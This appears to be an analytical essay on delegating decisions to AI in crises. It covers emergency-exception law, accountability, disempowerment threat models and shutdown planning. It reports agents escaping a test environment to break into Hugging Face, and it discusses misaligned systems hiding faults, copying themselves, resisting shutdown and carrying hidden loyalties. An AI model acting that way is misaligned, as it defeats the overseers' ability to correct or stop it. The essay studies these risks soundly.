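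These results all describe specific model versions. Payne expected newer models to replace his three shortly, and Jensen and colleagues had already used different versions of Claude and Gemini. The exact percentages will soon be out of date. The finding that a model can look restrained in one setting and escalate sharply in another is more likely to last, and it is a reason to test each new version under pressure.

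### Advice before launch authority

"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios. He is more concerned about decision support, where strategists already get advice from models that shapes their discussions. The American military used Claude to rank targets for its war against Iran. In his essay, Payne expects militaries to use models in combat decisions soon, at levels well below nuclear use.

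A model that reacts strongly to deadlines could do harm as an adviser, even with no authority to launch nuclear weapons. Suppose a staff officer types that the commander has until midnight to act and will otherwise lose the province. If the model reacts as GPT-5.2 did, the deadline may turn a cautious recommendation into a forceful one. The recommendation will come with a plausible explanation, so the officer would have no reason to suspect that the wording had changed it.

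The commander could ask the model the same question several times, with and without the deadline and with the options in a different order, to see whether the recommendation changes. This might take a few minutes. If removing the deadline reverses the advice, she should ask whether the deadline is real and who set it. In the war against Iran, for example, Washington had chosen its own deadline.

None of these studies gave the models' advice to a human decision-maker. A leader might dismiss a recommendation to threaten nuclear use, or come to see it as one ordinary option among five. Jensen and colleagues worry about the second possibility because tools that readily suggest nuclear threats could help normalize them. They recommend studying people and models together, in longer exchanges than a single multiple-choice question.

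## Emergency exceptions in law, and who is accountable

Unlike the invented governments in Payne's nuclear games, which answered to no law, real agencies usually have to test an AI system, document it or get approval before they use it. Many of these rules contain an exception for emergencies. There is a good case for such exceptions, because people can die while a useful system is delayed. But the exceptions also remove a check when officials are tired and hurried, and least able to make up for it with their own judgment.

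The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires a conformity assessment to establish that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, but Article 46 lets authorities allow a system into use before the assessment is complete. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons but allows a waiver. The White House Office of Management and Budget's Memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies but lets an agency waive them.

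| | AI Act, Article 46 | Directive 3000.09 | Memorandum M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it lifts | The conformity assessment before use | Senior review before development and again before fielding | One or more minimum practices, such as testing |
| Who may invoke it | A national market surveillance authority, on request. In urgent cases, police or civil protection authorities may start first and ask afterwards | The deputy secretary of defense, at the request of any of four senior officials | The agency's chief AI officer |
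| Ground | Exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, the environment, or key industry and infrastructure. The urgent route needs a public-security emergency or an imminent threat to life or safety | "Urgent military need", which the directive does not define | The practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations |
| How long | A limited period, while the assessment continues | No limit | No fixed limit, but the officer may revoke it at any time |
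| Who learns of it | The European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object | The defense committees of Congress, within 30 days | The budget office, and the public through a summary |
| Duties that remain | The requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight | Testing, legal review, operator training and the law of war | Any practice that the officer has not waived |

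### Dropping the check or dropping the duty

Article 46 and Directive 3000.09 remove a check but keep the duties that officials would have checked. For example, the Pentagon must still test a weapon that has skipped senior review. M-25-21 lets an agency drop the duty itself, including testing, provided that it records why.

Article 46 is stricter than the ordinary procedure in one respect. It requires a public authority to conclude that the system meets the requirements before authorising it, whereas the AI Act ordinarily lets the provider assess its own system for most public-sector uses. The urgent route weakens this protection because the system can start making decisions before the authority has looked at it. If the authority then refuses authorisation, the users must stop using the system at once and discard its results.

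Human oversight is one of the requirements that remain. *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. According to SAIG, a website that explains the article, the organisation using the system must also assign oversight to competent, trained staff. An agency can buy such a system in a day, but training staff to judge when to stop it takes longer.

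The Pentagon normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and three to approve it again before fielding, according to the Congressional Research Service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews at the request of any of four officials, each of whom takes part in at least one of them. An official who finds the process too slow can therefore ask to bypass the other reviewers. After a waiver, the armed service that wants the weapon must still test it and have lawyers review it, but no senior panel checks that it has done so.

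Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole, and the fact that it has no time limit supports that view. But the directive's ordinary exemptions may matter more. Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks need no senior review if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. Patriot's automatic mode against missiles appears to qualify. The review also doesn't cover weapons that only find and rank targets for a person to select, so software like Maven would probably not have needed a waiver.

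There is little evidence of how officials use the waiver. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either no programme had met the conditions for review or those that did had received waivers. Until recently, the public and most of Congress had no way to tell which was true.

### What is in force in late 2026

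Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those that decide who gets public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

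The regulation postponed the sections on classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of their suppliers and users. These sections include Article 14. Article 46, the emergency exception, is in a later section that the regulation did not postpone, so it has presumably applied since 2 August 2026, even though the rules it makes exceptions to do not yet apply.

Providers and users of AI systems already have a related duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The 2026 regulation softened this duty too, making clear that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. An office could probably comply by offering a short course, which would fall well short of preparing someone to overrule a system during a disaster.

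The US Congress has closed part of the gap in Directive 3000.09. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (archived by AGORA) requires the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. A waiver does not need the committees' consent, and in a short war they might learn of it only after the fighting had ended. The requirement also applies to waivers under any later directive that replaces 3000.09.

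In June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum to speed up the use of AI in national security. It orders the secretary to issue a policy update, according to Edwards (2026) in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, so the 2023 text may not last. The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new doctrine forecasts a shift from people starting each action to people monitoring actions that AI starts, or from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If the forecast shift becomes normal practice, commanders will have less need for an emergency waiver.

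M-25-21 gave agencies until April 2026 to apply its minimum practices to high-impact systems. The example below assumes that the budget office has kept the 2025 wording.

### An earthquake and a 48-hour deadline

Suppose an earthquake destroys much of a city. Within 48 hours, a government agency wants to use new software that ranks 40,000 households for shelter and cash by combining satellite images with phone records. Nobody has tested the software in a real disaster.

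If this happens in an EU country in November 2026, the AI Act requires no conformity assessment, so the agency does not need the exemption in Article 46. Data protection law and national administrative law still apply. A public body using a high-risk system that was in service before December 2027 has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes the design first. Software adopted in haste could therefore run for more than three and a half years without meeting the requirements for high-risk AI.

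If the same earthquake happened in January 2028, the answer would be different for a newly introduced system. Software that decides who may receive essential public assistance is high-risk under the Act. If lives were in imminent danger, a civil protection authority could start using it at once, as long as it requested authorisation without undue delay. A welfare ministry would have to wait for authorisation. In either case authorisation might be refused, because the software would still have to meet requirements that include testing. The civil protection authority would then have to discard any ranking the software had produced, but it could hardly take tents back from families already living in them.

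The answer also depends on what the software ranks. If it only divides lorries among districts and makes no judgment about individual people, it may not count as high-risk, even though a mistake could leave thousands of people without water.

In the United States, M-25-21 would cover a federal civilian agency using the software, because the software would largely determine access to critical government services. To waive a required practice, the chief AI officer would have to determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of this system in this setting, that a waiver is justified. Since the waiver applies to particular practices, each should need its own argument. There may be no time for lengthy testing or public consultation, but the officer would have little reason to waive an appeal process for rejected families, because it does not delay the first delivery.

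The case for waiving all testing is weak, because a few teams could check the software's rejections in a day. Staff could visit 60 households chosen at random from those the software rejected. If 5 percent or more of the rejected households needed help, the chance of finding none that did would be below 5 percent. The check would not prove the software safe, but it would probably reveal whether the software had missed an entire type of building.

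M-25-21 does not bind a state, a county or a charity, although any of them might distribute the aid. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so it would not apply to the example even if soldiers ran the relief operation. In that case, M-25-21 might cover their software, as long as it was not part of a national security system.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose the software leaves a village off the list, and people there die of cold. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias explained why blame is hard to assign. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does if they could control it and knew enough to foresee the result. But the makers of a machine that learns cannot fully predict its behaviour, and its operators cannot fully control it. Matthias concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed for some of the harms such machines would cause.

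Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it could choose wrongly. The commander sent it, but the more autonomous it is, the less his orders determine what it does. Punishing the machine would achieve nothing, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argued that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death.

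The usual reply is that people are responsible for the decision to delegate. The official who approved the aid software could have known that untested software was likely to miss some people, and that a day of visits might reveal this, even if she could not have known which village it would miss. She is responsible for taking that risk, just as a hospital manager is responsible for putting an untrained doctor on the night shift. The same reasoning applies to designers who left out a warning and commanders who used a weapon in conditions where nobody had tested it.

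This reply closes most of the gap, but a carefully tested system may still fail in a way that no reasonable person would have foreseen. Bridges and medicines also fail this way, and governments can compensate the victims without finding anyone at fault. Sparrow would object that killing in war demands more than compensation, and his argument is stronger for war than for aid. It is weaker for older systems such as Patriot, because engineers wrote Patriot's classification rules and could have narrowed them.

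In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions, and no person had individually directed any of them. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) nevertheless traces the event to human choices. OpenAI had told the agents to pursue advanced hacking, made them less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed.

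DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, accepts that the organisation should answer for such harm, but thinks the threat of punishment can't restrain an AI system at the moment it acts. A human operator tempted to cut corners knows she may lose her job, whereas an AI system has no career to lose. Developers might try to give a system a stake in its own future, but it could then hide its defects or resist a shutdown to protect itself. DeBardeleben instead proposes restricting what the system can do, in proportion to how much harm it could cause and how hard that harm would be to undo.

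### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described a different failure in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), in which the wrong person takes the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her cases include the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

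The reprimand that an Army board recommended for the Patriot tactical director in 2003 would have been similar. After the earthquake, the person most likely to be blamed would be a caseworker who approved the software's list at three in the morning. Her name would be in the file, while the decisions to buy the software and not to test it might be spread over a dozen meetings.

Requiring human oversight can make this worse if an agency complies by appointing someone who has no real chance to intervene. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, dispute that a person's formal presence is enough for accountability. They argue for a "non-delegable core" of decisions for which a human must remain answerable however capable the system is. Their claim is about who has authority, so better software would not refute it. But they also hold that a government fails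 the public if it refuses to use a system that would clearly help.

Whoever oversees the aid list should have time to examine it, information from outside the software, and authority to reject it without asking permission. If any of these is missing, the person who set up the arrangement should answer for the result before the caseworker does. The American exceptions make that easier by requiring a particular senior official to grant the waiver. Article 46 gives the power to institutions, so a member state would have to decide whose signature it needs.

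### What administrative law can lend

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to bodies that know more than they do. A parliament can't assess every medicine, so it creates an agency to do it and tries to stop the agency from pursuing its own aims. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from how American law manages this kind of delegation. Caputo writes about using AI to help govern AI, for example by setting the thresholds for safety tests, and calls his analysis preliminary. The lessons still apply fairly well to a crisis.

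When Congress delegates power to an agency, American law requires it to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. By that standard, "help those in need" would be too vague an instruction for the aid software. If the instruction is "rank households in these four districts by damage to their homes, for the next 14 days", the staff know what the software may do and can notice when it does something else. Caputo would also keep some decisions away from AI or under close human direction, and mentions autonomous military AI as a candidate.

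Courts often lack the expertise to judge whether an agency's decision was right, but they can ask whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than ones it made up afterwards. Caputo suggests that techniques for inspecting an AI system's internal workings might one day give judges better assurance of this than they can get from human officials. These techniques have not yet been shown to do this, and for now a language model can produce a fluent justification for almost any ranking.

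Public participation is harder to fit into an emergency. American agencies normally publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it, which takes months. The law lets them skip this step for "good cause", which can include emergencies. An agency that expects earthquakes could instead consult the public about the ranking rule before one happens.

The remaining safeguard is the ability to revoke delegated power. The EU's 2026 regulation contains a good model, though it gives the power to the European Commission rather than a machine. The Commission may change certain details of the AI Act for five years, and Parliament or the governments of the member states can revoke that power at any time. Each change takes effect only if neither objects within three months. But the five-year term renews automatically unless one of them opposes it, and revoking the power does not undo changes already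 in force. Similarly, when an agency switches off its aid software, this does not recover money already paid out. The agency also needs another way to decide, just as England had teachers' grades to use when it reversed the exam results.

As DeBardeleben's argument makes clear, the comparison with agencies is limited because an agency has a head whom a court can summon and a minister can dismiss. An AI system has no such person unless the law appoints one, so a limited mandate for an AI system must also name the official who holds it.

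### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Specialists often propose five safeguards for emergency delegation: logs, independent review after the event, triggers agreed in advance, exercises without the system, and expiry dates. Nobody has tested them together in a real emergency, and some have much stronger evidence than others.

Keeping logs has the best support. Investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face because records of the agents' actions survived. By contrast, the US military says it cannot tell which of its strikes used AI. The log should cover the human reviewer's work as well as the software's output, because otherwise it will show that she approved the list but not whether she read it. After an earthquake, the agency would need to store the log on a machine that works without a network.

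Independent review can find causes, as the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss did, but those causes may still go unfixed, as Patriot's poor test results in 2006 showed. A government can also withhold the findings, as the United States has done so far with its Minab inquiry. Setting a publication date before the emergency would make withholding them harder. DeBardeleben wants similar independence while a system is running, so that the process that proposes an action is never the only one to approve and audit it. This is sensible engineering, but he offers no experimental evidence for it.

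The best evidence on triggers comes from automatic trading pauses, which act on a price that everyone can see. The legal exceptions depend on judgments of "urgent military need" or "exceptional reasons", and the people who make those judgments may be the ones who want the system. A disaster agency could instead use a measurable condition, such as the closure of most registration offices for more than 24 hours. This would prevent officials from declaring some emergencies for convenience, but it would also exclude a real emergency that nobody had imagined, so a senior official would still need a way to act outside the rule and explain the decision afterwards.

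The evidence for holding exercises without the system is indirect, since it comes mainly from Patriot crews that lost skills. It does not show whether one drill a year is enough for an aid office. An agency could find out cheaply by timing its staff as they rank 100 invented households by hand, then repeating the test after six months of using the software.

Expiry dates are easy to write, but of the measures discussed here they have the least evidence behind them. They force someone to review the decision, but officials who have come to depend on a system may simply renew it. The default therefore matters more than the date. If the authority continues unless someone objects, as the Commission's powers do, an overworked office will keep the software. If it lapses without a renewal, the agency must find an official willing to sign for another period, and the law could require that official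 to first publish the errors found in the last one.

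## The argument that emergency delegation could become permanent

Several researchers worry that dependence on AI could grow over a series of crises until people can't take back control of important institutions. The argument has five steps.

1. A crisis weakens institutions, which lose staff, money, time or public trust.
2. AI systems take over functions that the institutions can no longer perform.
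3. Skills, staff and alternatives decay, because nobody practises the old methods or pays to maintain them.
4. The next crisis meets people who are less able to manage without AI, so they delegate more.
5. Taking control back becomes too costly or impossible.

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. None of the first four steps requires misalignment. A hospital that schedules operations with a perfectly obedient program will still lose the clerks who used to do it. Even the last step can happen with obedient AI, if switching it off would do more harm than leaving it on. But misalignment could make a return to human control impossible rather than just harmful, because a misaligned system might conceal its faults or copy itself to other machines instead of helping staff to replace it, as an obedient system would.

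*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of both meaningful human influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to restore it. The paper stresses that delegation alone does not meet this definition, because people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system. Each of the five steps in the sequence also needs its own evidence. If each had an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would have about a 33 percent chance.

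### Sudden failure and slow dependence

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described how this could happen suddenly in *What failure looks like* (2019). He feared that training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well only while that serves them. As society automates more, it may become unable to recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail together. Christiano expected such a failure to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock would push a few systems outside the conditions they were trained for, their failures would make the shock worse, and more systems would then fail.

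The catastrophe Christiano describes involves misaligned AI, but ordinary software can also fail on many machines at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Technicians repaired most of them within days, many by hand. The incident is good evidence that correlated failures happen, but it also shows that people can recover from a large one if they still know how to fix the machines.

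Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control without any sudden failure. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent. If AI replaces the workers, a strike no longer stops production, and a government that collects most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to please voters. A crisis would speed up this replacement, but the argument requires neither an emergency nor AI systems that plot against anyone.

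The essay *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* explains why people might not stop such a process once it was going badly. In a disempowerment spiral, a threat weakens the ability to respond to that same threat. For example, a criminal gang that intimidates witnesses and bribes police becomes harder to prosecute, which lets it intimidate and bribe more people. Responding to a threat requires understanding the problem, being able to act on it, and coordinating with others. An aid office could lose all three if nobody there can tell that its software is misallocating food or do the allocation by hand, and the other agencies won't change systems at the same time.

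The essay also argues that people pass the point of no return well before they lose all their power. Suppose a problem takes 20 people to contain and grows by half each year, while the agency responsible has 60 staff and loses 10 a year. After two years, containing the problem takes 45 people and the agency has 40. It still has two-thirds of its original staff but can no longer catch up without outside help. The essay proposes that most existential risks would involve such a spiral, but says there is no "tight argument" for this.

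Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, considers several crises that make one another worse. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, describes four ways in which harms from AI could weaken a society's response to other harms:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as COVID-19 left British health services with little spare capacity.
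- Wealthy people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, and lose interest in fixing the problem.
- Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what the problem is.

In Bales's scenario, organisations that refuse to delegate would lose to competitors that do. AI systems might eventually make most of the important decisions, each serving one group's interests or a measurable target such as economic output. Bales assumes, for the sake of argument, that nobody builds AI with insatiable goals. He claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to study, and he doesn't estimate how likely it is. He also deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI could help.

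The agreement among these accounts is weaker evidence than it seems, because they come from a small group of people who read each other's work. Bales cites Christiano and Kulveit, and the essay on spirals thanks Bales for comments.

### Expert opinion on losing human agency

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a larger group, 272 AI experts. They rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025 and saw each other's answers between rounds. One risk was the loss of human agency and autonomy, which includes people delegating key decisions to AI and becoming "cognitively enfeebled". Of the experts, 127 claimed expertise in this risk.

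This risk was not among the five that the experts rated most severe. But they gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. One expert feared that people would come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that they could not "just turn it off".

The survey measures opinion on a broader subject than emergency delegation. One expert who rated this risk was thinking about gradual disempowerment, and another about people who use chatbots as therapists. "Catastrophe" could mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or a worldwide collapse of democracy, so a long outage could qualify by costing $100 billion without anyone permanently losing control. The experts may also worry more than most, because many volunteered for a survey about AI risk. Saeri and colleagues note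 that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

### How long emergency powers last

No society has been through all five steps with AI, so the closest historical evidence comes from powers that governments took in earlier crises. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew in each major crisis of the twentieth century and never fully shrank back, a pattern known as the ratchet effect. For example, Congress made employers deduct income tax from wages in 1943 to help pay for the war, and employers still do this today.

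Spending followed the pattern only weakly after the Second World War. Federal spending rose from about 10 percent of national output in 1940 to over 40 percent in 1944, then fell to between 11 and 12 percent by 1948. Higgs cared more about government authority than budgets, and his case is stronger for authority. But government may also have grown for other reasons. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built a larger state relative to its economy than the United States did.

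Formal states of emergency often outlast their causes. In 1973 a Senate committee found that the United States had been in a declared emergency continuously since 1933. Congress responded with a 1976 law under which each emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. By the early 2020s about 40 emergencies were in force at once. Most of them authorise sanctions on foreigners, so they affect American life less than their number implies, but the repeated renewals suggest that an expiry date is a weak safeguard when one person can extend it.

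Emergency powers can also outlast the formal end of an emergency. France declared a state of emergency after the 2015 Paris attacks and lifted it two years later, but first wrote several of the powers into ordinary law. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The emergencies may not have caused all of the increase, since a war or an economic collapse can damage a democracy by itself.

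Governments do give powers back, though. In December 1917, when war traffic had jammed the American railways, President Wilson took control of them to coordinate the traffic. He returned them to the companies in March 1920. Congress had required their return after the war, and the companies still existed, with many of the same people running the trains. But Congress also gave regulators more power over the railways, so the companies did not regain all their former control.

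Britain's wartime identity cards lasted longer. The government introduced them in 1939 for conscription, security and rationing, but government agencies found new uses for the records, and 39 agencies were using them by 1950. That year, a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman. The judges who heard his appeal criticised the use of a wartime law in peacetime, and the government abolished the cards in 1952, almost seven years after the war ended.

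This history supports the claim that emergency arrangements tend to persist, but it is much weaker evidence that they become irreversible. It also concerns legal authority, which a parliament can revoke quickly. Rebuilding a skilled workforce takes longer, so dependence on AI could be harder to undo than an emergency law.

### A leader with obedient AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a related danger, in which only a few people keep control. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their work might be loyal to one leader, or have a hidden loyalty that someone trained into them. A small group might also have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

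An emergency would give such a leader a reason to deploy the systems quickly and suspend the usual checks. Reluctant soldiers and police can obstruct a leader, as they did in South Korea. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within about six hours. The Constitutional Court, which later removed him from office, said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines that followed orders exactly might have sealed the building before lawmakers could vote.

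The coup argument applies even if AI systems are not misaligned, and it complicates the usual remedy for misalignment, which is to build obedient systems with an off switch. Such a system is safe only if the person who controls it is trustworthy. Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to make AI systems refuse to help with coups, check them for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to advanced capabilities. But a system that can refuse a president's order is harder to control, and it would have to judge what is lawful during an emergency, when the law may have just changed. Sharing access avoids that problem but lets more people use powerful systems.

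### Why switching off may do more harm

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses "slow capture" to mean a gradual loss of control over several years, as important sectors come to depend on AI and people lose the skills to run them. In an extreme case, stopping an AI system might mean cutting off networks or electricity. Gruetzemacher expects that a widespread shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

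A simple rule with invented numbers shows how dependence protects even a bad system. Switching it off is worthwhile if

hN > DT

where h is the avoidable harm the system does each day, N is the number of days it would otherwise stay in use, D is the daily harm from being without it, and T is the number of days people need to take over the work. Suppose a program that orders hospital supplies does 2 units of avoidable harm a day, and being without it costs 50. If the former staff are still nearby and can take over in 10 days, switching it off costs 500 units and pays for itself after 250 days. If they have left and new staff need 200 days of training, the cost is 10,000 units and takes almost 14 years to recover. A minister who expects to be in office for four years will leave the program on, even though it is obedient and everyone knows it is flawed.

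However, the hospital could train new staff while the program keeps running. If training takes 200 days and costs 5 units a day, the change costs 1,000 units instead of 10,000 and pays for itself within 500 days of the handover. Dependence is therefore a strong barrier to a sudden shutdown but a much weaker one to gradual replacement. Gradual replacement works only if somebody is willing to pay for it and the system is safe enough to leave running for those 200 days. People may not be able to wait that long if a misaligned system is doing serious damage.

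In May 2021, Ireland's health service shut down all its IT systems to stop a ransomware attack from spreading. Hospitals cancelled many appointments but continued to treat patients using paper records, and it took about four months to restore all the servers. Those systems were not AI, and the staff still knew how to work on paper. A hospital that had left its scheduling and triage to AI for 15 years might not have enough staff who knew how to do that work on paper.

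One institution's preparation may also depend on another's. A hospital can practise ordering drugs by telephone, but the practice will not help if the wholesaler has no staff left to answer the phone. Restoring human control of a supply chain means restoring it at several companies at once, some of them in other countries.

### Preparing to live without the system

Gruetzemacher suggests using a severe shutdown only when the damage from an incident is roughly as large as the damage the shutdown would cause. A society more dependent on AI must therefore tolerate more harm before acting. Food reserves, secure supplies of medicine and backup power would lower that threshold, and officials would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew people could survive it.

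The paper also proposes physical controls that software cannot bypass. Power stations would have a manual shutdown, and restarting them would require two people to prove their identities in person. Robots would stop working unless human-controlled equipment periodically renewed their authorisation. After an incident, systems would restart in a limited "safe mode" while engineers checked that the cause was gone, because reconnecting everything too early could start the incident again.

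These are proposals, and some could do harm in the isolation that makes delegation attractive. If an earthquake destroyed the equipment that authorised the robots, they would stop, which is the right default for an armed drone but a bad one for a robot carrying insulin. Gruetzemacher also recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental losses of control, designed to disconnect the AI if the breaker fails. Circuit breakers suit a sudden cascade, like a market crash, but slow capture might never trip one because nothing may change abruptly. To detect it, officials would have to track a slower-moving measure, such as how many days each service could run by hand.

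### Objections

Competition between AI systems could prevent any one of them from becoming indispensable. An agency with five possible suppliers can drop one whose product fails, and can use one company's system to check another's. Several misaligned systems might also have conflicting goals, which would make it harder for them to act together against people. But competition protects an agency better from dependence on a particular supplier than from dependence on AI in general. Suppliers that build on the same few models may fail together. Competition is also a reason to delegate more, as Bales argues.

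People can adapt and recover lost skills, though the argument can make the loss look irreversible. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars once satellite positioning made it seem unnecessary, then resumed in 2015, partly because of concern about cyberattacks and before any defeat in war had forced the change. Disaster research also gives good reason to expect people to improvise when systems fail. But improvisation works best for tasks people can learn quickly, such as searching rubble or moving supplies, and there is much less reason to rely on it for balancing a national power grid after the last experienced operators have retired. The loss of skill among Patriot crews supports the third step of the argument, but evidence from one weapon system can't establish how fast skills would decline across a whole society.

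The most serious practical objection is that refusing useful AI can also start the spiral. If a collapsing relief agency rejects software that could find hungry families, people may die to avoid a speculative harm. The agency will also lose staff and public trust, which leaves it weaker for the next crisis. Bales acknowledges that AI in government and infrastructure might increase a state's capacity, and the essay on spirals itself recommends investing in new tools. The permanence argument is therefore a weak reason to refuse AI help in an emergency and a better reason to attach conditions to it.

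An agency could, for instance, spend part of what it saves on keeping people in practice. If software does the work of 40 caseworkers, the agency could keep eight of them to decide a fifth of the cases by hand, for a fifth of the wages it would have saved. It could check the software's decisions against theirs, and they could train others if it had to switch the software off. The agency may have nobody to spare for this in the first weeks of a disaster, but when it adopts the software it could set a date for hiring and training these caseworkers, early enough that the people who used to do the work can still teach them.
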